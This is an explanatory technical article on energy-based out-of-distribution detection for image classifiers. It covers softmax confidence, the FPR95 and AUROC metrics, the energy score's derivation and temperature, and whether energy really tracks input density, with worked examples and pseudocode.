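# Energy-based out-of-distribution detection: using a network's logits to flag inputs it should not be trusted on

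## What does it mean to flag an input that a model should not trust?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It is usually applied to classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can handle them.

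A network trained only on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, has no class for digits. If it is given a photograph of a house number from the SVHN collection, it still returns one of its ten classes, with a probability attached. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) put one picture from each collection through such a network. The top class got a probability of 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for the house number. Someone who saw only those probabilities would trust both answers about equally, even though the answer for the house number must be wrong.

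*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, traces the problem to the closed-world assumption that every future input comes from the same distribution as the training data. It gives the example of users uploading selfies to a food classifier, which violates this assumption. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from another distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. By this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for a classifier of animals, but an odd-looking dog is not if the training distribution occasionally produces such dogs.

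### From logits to a flag

An image classifier turns pixels into an answer in stages. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the activations of the last hidden layer are the network's features. From the features the final layer computes one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

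$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. This holds even when the picture shows none of the $K$ things, because the formula has no term for "none of these". The largest of the probabilities is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

Exponentials grow fast, so a modest lead among the logits becomes a large lead among the probabilities. If nine of ten logits are equal and the tenth is higher by 2, softmax confidence is 45%. A lead of 4 gives 86%, and a lead of 7 gives 99%.

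A detector consists of a score, which is one number per input, and a threshold. A high score usually means the input is familiar, so the detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags the rest. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass. A detector is post hoc if its score can be computed from an already trained network without retraining it. Post hoc scores include softmax confidence, the largest logit, and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. These scores help users decide whether to rely on the classifier's predictions, without changing the predictions themselves.

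### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An input can differ from the training data in its class, which is called semantic shift, or in its appearance, which is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes and illustrates them with a deployed vision system. Semantic shift occurs when the system encounters a bicycle but has never learned that class, and covariate shift occurs when familiar categories look different at night. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) make the same distinction.

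The distinction matters because the right response differs. A blurry dog is still a dog, as Zhang and colleagues put it, and a good classifier should still label it as one. Most work on OOD detection therefore aims to detect only semantic shift, and counts a flag on the blurry dog as an error. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as in medical imaging, where a hospital may want answers only on scans that closely match the training data. A change in appearance is then enough reason to refuse. They also offer a looser definition that covers both cases, in which an input is OOD if the model cannot generalise to it or its builders do not want it to. So whatever score they use, the builders must partly decide what counts as OOD based on the application.

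OOD inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of images, so they differ in their classes but hardly in photographic style. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both, so a detector may succeed on them by reacting to style. ImageNet has too many classes to sort its test sets by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how well existing detectors did on them, and called the harder ones near-OOD.

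The same few datasets turn up in most experiments:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN consists of digits from photographed house numbers.
- Textures consists of pictures of textural patterns.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

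In a typical test, researchers train on one dataset and draw OOD inputs from others. They first have to check for overlap. If birds are a training class, for example, a bird left in the OOD set would be scored as an error when the detector rightly accepted it. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection Places365 for this reason.

### FPR95 and AUROC on ten scores

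Suppose that a detector gives the following scores to five ID and five OOD inputs.

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 12, 11, 10, 9, 6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 8, 7, 5, 4, 2 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better. With only five ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be just below 6. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 8 and 7, which makes FPR95 two in five, or 40%.

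AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The table allows 25 such pairs. The ID inputs at 12, 11, 10 and 9 each beat all five OOD inputs, which makes 20 wins, and the one at 6 beats three of them. AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves.)

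The two measures can change quite differently because FPR95 depends heavily on the few least typical ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all pairs. If the lowest ID score were 3 instead of 6, FPR95 would double to 80%, but AUROC would fall only to 0.84.

In OOD detection, a false positive, as counted in the false positive rate (FPR), is usually an OOD input that the detector fails to flag, rather than the false alarm most readers would expect. This is because Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, call ID inputs positive, and so do Liu and colleagues. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows this usage. A false alarm is an ID input that the detector flags, and the FPR95 threshold is set so that the detector flags about 5% of ID inputs.

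Zhang and colleagues, however, call OOD inputs positive. Under their definitions, the threshold has to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and the false positive rate is the share of ID inputs flagged at that threshold. In the table, catching all five OOD inputs means flagging everything up to 8, including the ID input at 6. The false positive rate is therefore 20%, whereas the other convention gave 40% from the same scores. AUROC is 0.92 under both conventions, so it is the safer figure to compare across papers.

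### The softmax-confidence baseline

Research on the task began with softmax confidence, the simplest score available. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated low softmax confidence from an ordinary trained classifier as a sign of an OOD input. The method needs no retraining or OOD examples. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 with CIFAR-10 as the training set and photographs of scenes as the OOD inputs.

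The confidence was still misleading as a probability. It averaged 72% on those scenes, none of which belonged to any CIFAR-10 class, and 91% when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Detection worked fairly well on the noise, with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to score even higher. The baseline relies on this ranking and doesn't need accurate probabilities, but the ranking sometimes fails too. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text averaged 93% confidence on weblog text, and AUROC fell to 0.61. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that the blog sentences were unusually close to the training data. They also used confidence to detect ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, so a low value can come from an unfamiliar input or from a familiar one that is hard to classify.

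The baseline did worse in later measurements. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on the house numbers in SVHN. The two distributions overlapped so much that a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of SVHN images, which is an FPR95 of 78%. For this network, inputs that a person would call far from the training data were no easier to catch than near ones. Blurred noise got an average confidence of 82.5%, compared with 76% for CIFAR-100 photographs.

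Hein and colleagues also proved that the fault comes from the structure of ReLU networks rather than from a particular training run. The units in these networks output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If we multiply an input by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays in a single region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. One logit almost always rises faster than the rest, so its lead grows without limit and softmax confidence approaches 100%.

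Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem, which relies on scaling an input up without limit, does not apply directly to images, but scaling can still produce high confidence on them. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the result back into the valid pixel range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of these images.

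One response, a method called ODIN, was to keep the softmax and adjust it. Liang and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. They also shifted each pixel slightly in the direction that raised the confidence, which raised it more for ID images than for OOD ones. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on crops from Tiny ImageNet, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. That figure overstates how well the method would work in deployment, because they tuned its settings on 1,000 images from each OOD test set, and a deployed system has no sample of the OOD inputs it will meet. Zhang and colleagues later tuned ODIN on separate validation images, with a different network. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than the plain baseline, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.88 for near-OOD inputs and 0.88 against 0.91 for far-OOD ones. A fixed temperature also doesn't help against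 the inputs in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit after it is divided by a constant.

ODIN was a sign that the useful information might be in the logits. At a very high temperature, the exponentials flatten out and the score tracks how far the largest logit is above the average. Yang and colleagues describe this as a return from probabilities to logits. Liu and colleagues computed their energy score from the logits without converting them to probabilities. For the two pictures whose softmax confidence was 1.0 and 0.99, the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

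## How is the energy score computed from a network's logits?

The scores of 11.19 and 7.11 come from a short calculation on the logits. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit, adds up the results and takes the natural logarithm of the sum:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

The sum of the exponentiated logits is the denominator of the softmax, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out, so a classifier that reports probabilities already computes it for every input. Dividing by the sum discards its size, which the energy score keeps.

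### From class energies to one score

The idea of an energy predates its use in OOD detection. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes models that assign a number, the energy, to every pair of an input and a possible answer. A low energy means the two fit together, and the model picks the answer with the lowest energy. For a picture of a truck, "truck" should have a lower energy than "airplane".

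Energies can be on any scale. To turn them into probabilities, LeCun and colleagues use the Gibbs distribution, a formula from statistical physics that makes low-energy states more probable:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-E(x,j)/T}}$$

The positive constant $T$ is the temperature, and a lower temperature favours the low-energy answers more strongly. Liu and colleagues matched this formula to the softmax. With $T = 1$ and

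$$E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$$

the two are identical. An ordinary classifier therefore already supplies an energy for each class, namely the logit with its sign reversed. A logit of 10 for "truck" is an energy of −10.

That gives $K$ energies per input, and a detector needs one. The Helmholtz free energy, also from physics, combines them:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-E(x,j)/T} = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

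Every class contributes to the sum, but the classes with the lowest energies contribute far more than the rest. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes the free energy as a soft minimum of the class energies. For example, a network with three classes and logits (10, 2, 1) has class energies of −10, −2 and −1. The exponentials of the logits are about 22,026.5, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 22,036.6. The logarithm of that sum is 10.0005, so the free energy is −10.0005, almost exactly the lowest class energy.

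The energy score is the free energy with its sign reversed, $S(x) = -E(x)$, so that familiar inputs score high. Papers differ on the sign. For example, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call the sign-reversed quantity "energy", and LeCun and colleagues print the free energy once with each sign. Before comparing two papers, it is worth checking whether high or low values mean familiar inputs in each.

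LeCun and colleagues used the free energy in a training loss and as a way to combine the possible values of a hidden variable when no single value was clearly the best. Liu and colleagues used it to compare different inputs. This is a bigger change than the formula suggests, because the standard loss for training classifiers depends only on the differences between the energies of the possible answers to the same input. LeCun and colleagues warned that an answer's energy therefore indicates its quality only when compared with the energies of the other answers. They also wrote that a system that detects faces by comparing an energy with a threshold must be trained so that the energy rises as the picture looks less like a face.

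The post hoc energy score doesn't require this extra training. It relies on ordinary classifier training to produce larger logits for familiar inputs, although that training doesn't directly optimize for this. Liu and colleagues justify this reliance by arguing that energy tracks how probable an input is.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

Softmax confidence and the energy score are closely related. Softmax confidence is the exponential of the largest logit divided by the softmax denominator, and the logarithm of that denominator is $S(x)$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

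$$\log p_{\max}(x) = f_{\max}(x) - S(x)$$

and therefore

$$S(x) = f_{\max}(x) - \log p_{\max}(x)$$

The energy score is the largest logit minus the logarithm of the confidence. When the confidence is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, so the score nearly equals the largest logit.

The logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) both give a softmax confidence of 0.9995, but their energy scores are 10.0 and 5.0. The second set is the first with 5 subtracted from every logit, which divides each exponential and the sum by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detectors for data made up of linked nodes, states the general rule that adding one constant to all the logits changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

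The same is true of Liu and colleagues' two pictures, which have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99. By the identity, the largest logit must have been about 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 7.10 for the house number. The confidence term accounts for only about 0.01 of the 4.08 gap between the scores, so the largest logit alone would have separated these two pictures just as well.

Liu and colleagues explain that softmax confidence loses information because two quantities offset each other. The logarithm of the confidence is the largest logit plus the energy, and for familiar inputs the largest logit tends to be higher and the energy lower.

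The level of the logits also varies among familiar inputs. *Softmax is not Enough* compares an easy and a difficult CIFAR-100 image, using a network trained on that dataset. Softmax confidence was similarly high for both, but the logits differed. A low energy score can therefore also come from a familiar but difficult image. Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same ambiguity in softmax confidence.

The energy score's dependence on the level of the logits is a weakness, because the training loss does not constrain that level. Adding 5 to every logit for some inputs but not others would leave the network's predictions and loss unchanged, but the energy scores of those inputs would change by 5. One remedy in the graph survey is NODE-SAFE, which during training limits how much the size and the sum of the logits vary from node to node.

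### When uncertainty raises the score

The minus sign in the identity has an awkward consequence. For a given largest logit, lower confidence makes the energy score higher.

Suppose the logits for three classes are (5, 5, 5). The softmax confidence is 0.33, the lowest possible value, and the energy score is $5 + \log 3$, or 6.1. The logits (5, −3, −4) give a confidence of 0.9995 but an energy score of only 5.0. A detector that flags scores below 5.5 would therefore flag the second input, despite its high confidence, and accept the first.

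So the formula doesn't guarantee that a near-uniform prediction gets a low score, contrary to a common reading. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024), which uses energy alongside other measures, states that logits concentrated on one class give a high score and a near-uniform prediction gives a low one. That is right if uncertain predictions come with small logits, as they often do.

The size of the effect depends on the number of classes. Softmax confidence can't be lower than $1/K$, so the confidence term adds at most $\log K$ to the largest logit:

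$$f_{\max}(x) \le S(x) \le f_{\max}(x) + \log K$$

*Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) treats this bound as well known. The score can exceed the largest logit by at most 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If all 1,000 logits are zero, they provide no evidence for any class, yet the score is 6.9. That is higher than the score of 6.0 when one logit is 6 and the other 999 are −5, although softmax confidence is 98% in that case.

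These examples are extreme. A fall in confidence from 99% to 50% adds only about 0.7 to the score, so a drop of a few units in the largest logit easily outweighs it. The energy score works when unfamiliar inputs lower the largest logit by more than the fall in confidence adds to the score.

Using the largest logit by itself avoids the problem. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) proposes this score under the name MaxLogit and lists as an advantage that it doesn't depend on the number of classes. But MaxLogit gives (5, 5, 5) and (5, −3, −4) the same score, even though the network is undecided in the first case and certain in the second. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the energy score as a smooth approximation of the largest logit, which explains why the two scores often behave alike.

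Shijo and colleagues point out that the three scores differ in how they treat the logits other than the largest. If the largest logit stays fixed and another one rises, the energy score goes up, softmax confidence goes down and the max logit stays the same. The best score depends on whether unfamiliar inputs tend to raise or lower these other logits, which varies between networks. Shijo and colleagues compared the scores on three ImageNet classifiers, and each score had the lowest FPR95 on one of them.

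Differences between classes can also distort the score. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) note in *TriScore* that some classes get larger logits than others on ordinary images even when the evidence for them is no stronger. Suppose the logit for "truck" usually runs 3 higher than the rest. An unfamiliar object that the network mistakes for a truck then gets about 3 extra points from that offset alone. Gursoy and Mansard correct for this by averaging each class's logit over a set of ID images and subtracting the average before computing the energy. *Class-wise Thresholding* leaves the score unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each class.

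### Temperature and its two limits

With the temperature left in, the energy score is

$$S_T(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

As $T$ approaches 0, dividing the logits by $T$ widens the gaps between them until the largest exponential dominates the sum, so the score approaches the max logit. The bound shows this too, since uncertainty can now add at most $T \log K$, which also approaches 0.

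At a very high temperature, every $f_j/T$ is close to 0. The exponential of a small number $u$ is roughly $1 + u$, so the sum is roughly $K$ plus the sum of the logits divided by $T$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $T$ gives

$$S_T(x) \approx T \log K + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j(x)$$

The first term is the same for every input, so only the mean logit affects the ranking. The three sets of logits from the earlier examples change places as the temperature rises:

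| Logits | Softmax confidence at T = 1 | Energy score, T near 0 | Energy score, T = 1 | Energy score, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 114.3 |
| (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 109.3 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.33 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 114.9 |

At $T = 100$ the undecided network has the highest score, because its mean logit is 5, while the mean of (10, 2, 1) is 4.3.

Liang and colleagues' ODIN detector, which applies a temperature to softmax confidence, improved as they raised the temperature, until further increases made little difference. At such high temperatures, softmax confidence still reflects how far the largest logit exceeds the mean logit, whereas the energy score ranks inputs by the mean logit alone.

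Liu and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 to 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 network. FPR95 rose with the temperature, so $T = 1$ worked best of those tested, and they recommended it as a setting that needs no tuning. They reported no results for temperatures below 1, so the experiment does not show whether lowering the temperature, which moves the score towards the max logit, would have helped.

The result may not carry over to every network either, because the effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the logits. If a second network's logits were twice as large as the first's, its ranking at $T = 1$ would match the first network's ranking at $T = 0.5$. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) does use a large temperature for the energy score, on a network trained with OOD examples. After that training, the scores of OOD inputs bunch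 together near the minimum, and the paper argues that a large $T$ smooths the distribution and widens the gap to ID inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) has the network learn a temperature between 0 and 1 for each input. This requires changing the network, so the method can't simply be added to an existing classifier.

### The calculation in code

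A program that follows the formula literally can fail on large logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of 100 is too large to store. The usual solution is to subtract the largest logit before taking exponentials and add it back at the end, which leaves the result unchanged. Most numerical libraries provide this as the function logsumexp.

```
energy_score(logits, T = 1):
    m = max(logits)
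    total = sum of exp((f - m) / T) for each f in logits
    return m + T * log(total)

choose_threshold(held_out_ID_inputs):
    scores = energy_score(network(x)) for each x
    return 5th percentile of scores

flag(x, threshold):
    return energy_score(network(x)) <= threshold
```

At $T = 1$, the return line of the first function is the same as the earlier identity relating energy to softmax confidence. The largest exponential is now $e^0 = 1$, so the confidence is 1 divided by the total, and the logarithm of the total is the negative logarithm of the confidence.

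Computing the score adds very little computation to running the classifier. For 1,000 classes it takes 1,000 exponentials and one logarithm, whereas an image network performs many millions of multiplications to produce the logits. ODIN requires more computation because it computes a gradient through the network to shift the pixels, then runs the network again on the altered image. Gursoy and Mansard's full detector, which combines energy with two other signals, runs the network on three versions of each image and computes a gradient for each. Liu and colleagues evaluated all six of their OOD test sets in about four minutes on one graphics processor, and running the network presumably took most of that time.

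Liu and colleagues call the score parameter-free, which is true of the formula at $T = 1$, but a detector still needs a threshold. They set it from ID data, so they need no OOD examples. The threshold is specific to one network because, according to LeCun and colleagues, energies have arbitrary units. A score of 7 may be typical of ID inputs for one classifier and unusually low for another, so anyone who retrains or replaces the classifier has to set the threshold again.

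## Does low energy mean that an input is probable?

Liu and colleagues attribute their score's success to a link with probability, describing energy scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs". The density $p(x)$ measures how probable an input and its close neighbours are under a distribution. If energy tracked the density of the training data, a low score would mean that the training distribution rarely or never produces such an input, which is nearly the definition of OOD.

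The link comes from a reinterpretation of classifiers by Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*.

### The density that a classifier defines

An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the input. This says nothing about how common the input is. Grathwohl and colleagues use the same logits to define a joint probability of the input and the class:

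$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the total of $e^{f_j(x)}$ over all classes and all possible images, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Summing over the classes leaves the density of the input alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}{Z} = \frac{e^{S(x)}}{Z}$$

Dividing the first formula by the second cancels $Z$ and gives back the softmax, so the class probabilities don't change. Grathwohl and colleagues call a classifier interpreted this way a joint energy-based model, or JEM.

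Computing $Z$ would require a sum over every possible image, which is infeasible, but Liu and colleagues point out that a detector doesn't need it. Taking logarithms gives $\log p(x) = S(x) - \log Z$, and $Z$ is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by $S(x)$ ranks them by $p(x)$. Whatever the value of $Z$, the gap of 4.08 between the scores of their two pictures makes the CIFAR-10 picture $e^{4.08}$, or about 59, times as probable as the house number.

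The algebra is correct, but $p(x)$ is a density that the network defines, and it need not resemble the density of the training data. Almost any score can define a density. For example, dividing softmax confidence by its total over all possible images would give a density exactly proportional to softmax confidence. Liu and colleagues call softmax confidence biased because its logarithm differs from $\log p(x)$ by an amount that varies between inputs. But they measure this bias against the density that the energy score defines, so the comparison favours energy only if that density is close to the training data's density.

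### Shifting the logits

Training a classifier does not guarantee that low-energy inputs are probable. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class $y$. Adding the same amount $c(x)$ to all of an input's logits changes its energy score from $S(x)$ to $S(x) + c(x)$ but leaves its class probabilities and loss unchanged. This amount can differ between inputs.

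*Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) states as a theorem that a classifier's energy need not equal $-\log p(x)$. Burapacheep and Li multiply the joint probability $p(x, y)$ by an arbitrary positive function $\phi(x)$, which is the same as adding $c(x) = \log \phi(x)$ to every logit. The class probabilities stay the same because $\phi(x)$ cancels, but the energy becomes $-\log[p(x)\phi(x)]$.

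Because $c(x)$ can be any function, we can set $c(x) = -2S(x)$, which makes the new score $-S(x)$. The classifier keeps the same accuracy and training loss, but its energy score ranks all inputs in reverse, so an AUROC of 0.91 becomes 0.09. We can also set $c(x) = \log q(x) - S(x)$, which makes the score equal to $\log q(x)$ for any density $q$. A perfect training loss is therefore compatible with every possible density, so no proof of alignment can rest on the loss alone.

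Grathwohl and colleagues point out this extra degree of freedom in the logits, which an ordinary classifier leaves unused and JEM uses to model the inputs. JEM adds a training term for $p(x)$, and that term does depend on $c(x)$.

The theorem shows that a badly misleading score is possible, but ordinary training may seldom produce one. The initial weights and the way training updates them could push the score in a useful direction even though the loss doesn't require it.

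### What a training step does to the score

Liu and colleagues argue that training helps by lowering the energy of ID inputs. Burapacheep and Li make this argument in steps for a closely related score. Reducing the loss raises the logit of the true class and lowers the others. The true class usually has the largest logit, which dominates the score, so the score should rise.

We can check this by taking one small step of gradient descent directly on the logits. With a step size $\eta$, the true class's logit rises by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, and every other logit falls by $\eta p_j$. A small change in logit $j$ changes $S$ by $p_j$ times as much. Adding up these effects gives

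$$\Delta S \approx \eta \left( p_y - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^2 \right)$$

Suppose a network assigns its two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.82, and the result depends on which class is true.

| Probability of the true class | Change in its logit | Change in the other logit | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correctly classified) | +0.1η | −0.1η | +0.08η |
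| 0.1 (misclassified) | +0.9η | −0.9η | −0.72η |

So the argument holds for the first example but fails for the second, where the step lowers the score by nine times as much as it raises it in the first. The score never falls if the true class has the highest probability, because the sum of the squared probabilities is a weighted average of the probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them. For a misclassified example, the score always falls with two classes, but with more classes it can rise if the true class's probability is only slightly below the highest.

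The two rows cancel if the network's 0.9 is accurate. Nine of every ten such examples then belong to the favoured class and one doesn't, so nine steps of +0.08 and one of −0.72 add up to zero. With any number of classes, cross-entropy doesn't push the score up or down on average when the class probabilities match the real frequencies.

The push that Liu and colleagues describe therefore depends on the network fitting its training examples more closely than this. Large image classifiers often do, since they can classify almost all of the training set correctly. Nearly every training step then raises the score, though by less as $p_y$ approaches 1. So the energy of training images probably falls, but whether a step lowers or raises an image's energy depends on how well the network classifies that image. Common kinds of image get more steps than rare ones, but those steps can cancel out if the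 images' class is ambiguous.

The calculation also changes the logits of one input at a time, but training changes weights that all inputs share. A step that raises the score of a truck image may therefore also raise the score of a house-number image. The argument covers only training inputs, so it can't show that OOD inputs end up with lower scores.

The same calculation suggests what settles $c(x)$ in practice. The changes to the logits always add up to zero. If the final layer is linear, plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the classes' weights unchanged, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, pulls that sum towards zero. The mean logit then tends towards zero for every input. Since $\log p_j = f_j - S$, a mean logit of exactly zero would give

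$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j$$

In such a network, the score depends only on the class probabilities, including the tiny ones that softmax confidence leaves out. Weight decay has removed the freedom to shift the logits, but it does this regardless of how common the input is.

### A network trained to model density

If the energy score works because it approximates density, then training a network to model density should make the score work better. We can test this with JEM, which Grathwohl and colleagues train on the sum of a cross-entropy loss and a density loss. For the density loss, they generate images from the network itself, starting from noise or an earlier generated image. At each step, they shift the pixels in the direction that raises $S$ and add a little random noise. After 20 steps, they update the weights to raise the score of the real images and lower the score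 of the generated ones. A shift $c(x)$ that favoured unrealistic images would now raise the loss, because the generated images would drift towards the unrealistic ones.

Liu and colleagues compare JEM with other networks trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROC for three sets of OOD images. The last set, CelebA, contains celebrities' faces.

| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
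| JEM, log p(x) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Since $\log p(x)$ is the energy score minus a constant, the first and third rows use the same formula. On SVHN, that formula does far better in the classifier, which was not trained to model density, than in JEM, which was. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' explanation of their results. Within JEM, softmax confidence also does better than the density estimate on all three sets.

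But the two networks differ in other ways. Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training. This alone raised their architecture's CIFAR-10 error from 4.2% to 6.4%. They also added noise to the training images. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.8% for Liu and colleagues' network. A fairer test would compare JEM with the energy score of an ordinary classifier trained by the same team. Grathwohl and colleagues trained such a classifier but report only its softmax confidence, which reached 0.93 on SVHN.

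JEM may also be a poor model of the density. Grathwohl and colleagues regularly had to restart training after it diverged, and they note that without $Z$ it is hard to verify that the network is learning a density at all. Among the images it generated, the 100 with the highest $\log p(x)$ were all cars. Within each class, images of centred objects on white backgrounds had the highest values, and those with colourful backgrounds had low values. Such a score could easily be high for a plain image of something unfamiliar.

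Even an accurate density can mislead, because an image may have a high density while the region around it contains so little probability that random samples almost never come from there. Grathwohl and colleagues tried to allow for this by measuring how steeply $\log p(x)$ changes around an image and treating a steep change as a sign of an OOD input. This raised JEM's AUROC on SVHN from 0.67 to 0.83.

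A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues asked why the energy score did so much better than JEM's $\log p(x)$ when the two differ only by a constant. The submitted table showed only JEM's softmax confidence, and the published one also gives $\log p(x)$. The reply satisfied the reviewer on this point, but the paper has no experiment that explains the gap. It stresses that JEM is hard to train, which may be part of the answer.

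A second reviewer noted that density models can fail at OOD detection and asked whether an energy score aligned with density would fail in the same way. Glow, a separate generative model that computes exact likelihoods, has an AUROC of only 0.05 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This is a problem for the density reading, because the more closely the energy score matched such a likelihood, the less reason there would be to expect good results on that pair.

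A third reviewer suggested normalising the network's outputs by using log-probabilities instead of logits. Taken literally, this would make the score 0 for every input, because the class probabilities always add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A likelihood must be normalised over inputs, whereas the softmax normalises only over classes. The meta-review of Liu and colleagues' paper recommended acceptance for the method's ease of use and its results, and asked for a clearer account of the method's advantage over JEM.

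### The same comparison with matched networks

A better-controlled study found the opposite on average. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) compared the energy score of an ordinary classifier with that of networks trained to model density, using the same type of network for both. It tested three methods of density training on images and on tables of measurements. Depending on the method, density training improved average precision, which like AUROC is better when higher, by a mean of 36% to 63%.

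The gains were uneven. On Segment, one of the tabular datasets, average precision rose from 33% for the classifier to 98% for contrastive divergence, a method close to JEM's. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the classifier got 48%, while the three density-trained networks got 61% (which varied widely between runs), 46% and 37%. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the classifier did best. Density training can therefore help a great deal, but in this study it did not reliably help on the image pairs that OOD researchers use most.

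Elflein and colleagues then added cross-entropy to the density training, as JEM does. Detection of realistic OOD inputs improved by 30% on average, while detection of artificial ones, such as noise and constant images, got 12% worse. When they gave cross-entropy more weight, the network's density grew exponentially with distance from the training data. They compare this with Hein and colleagues' theorem on softmax confidence. By the same reasoning, if the largest logit keeps rising at a constant rate as we scale an input up, $e^{S(x)}$ grows exponentially. Without a limit on the inputs, $Z$ would then be infinite and $p(x)$ would not exist. Pixels have a limited range, so the density exists for images, but it may be highest for images that look nothing like the training data.

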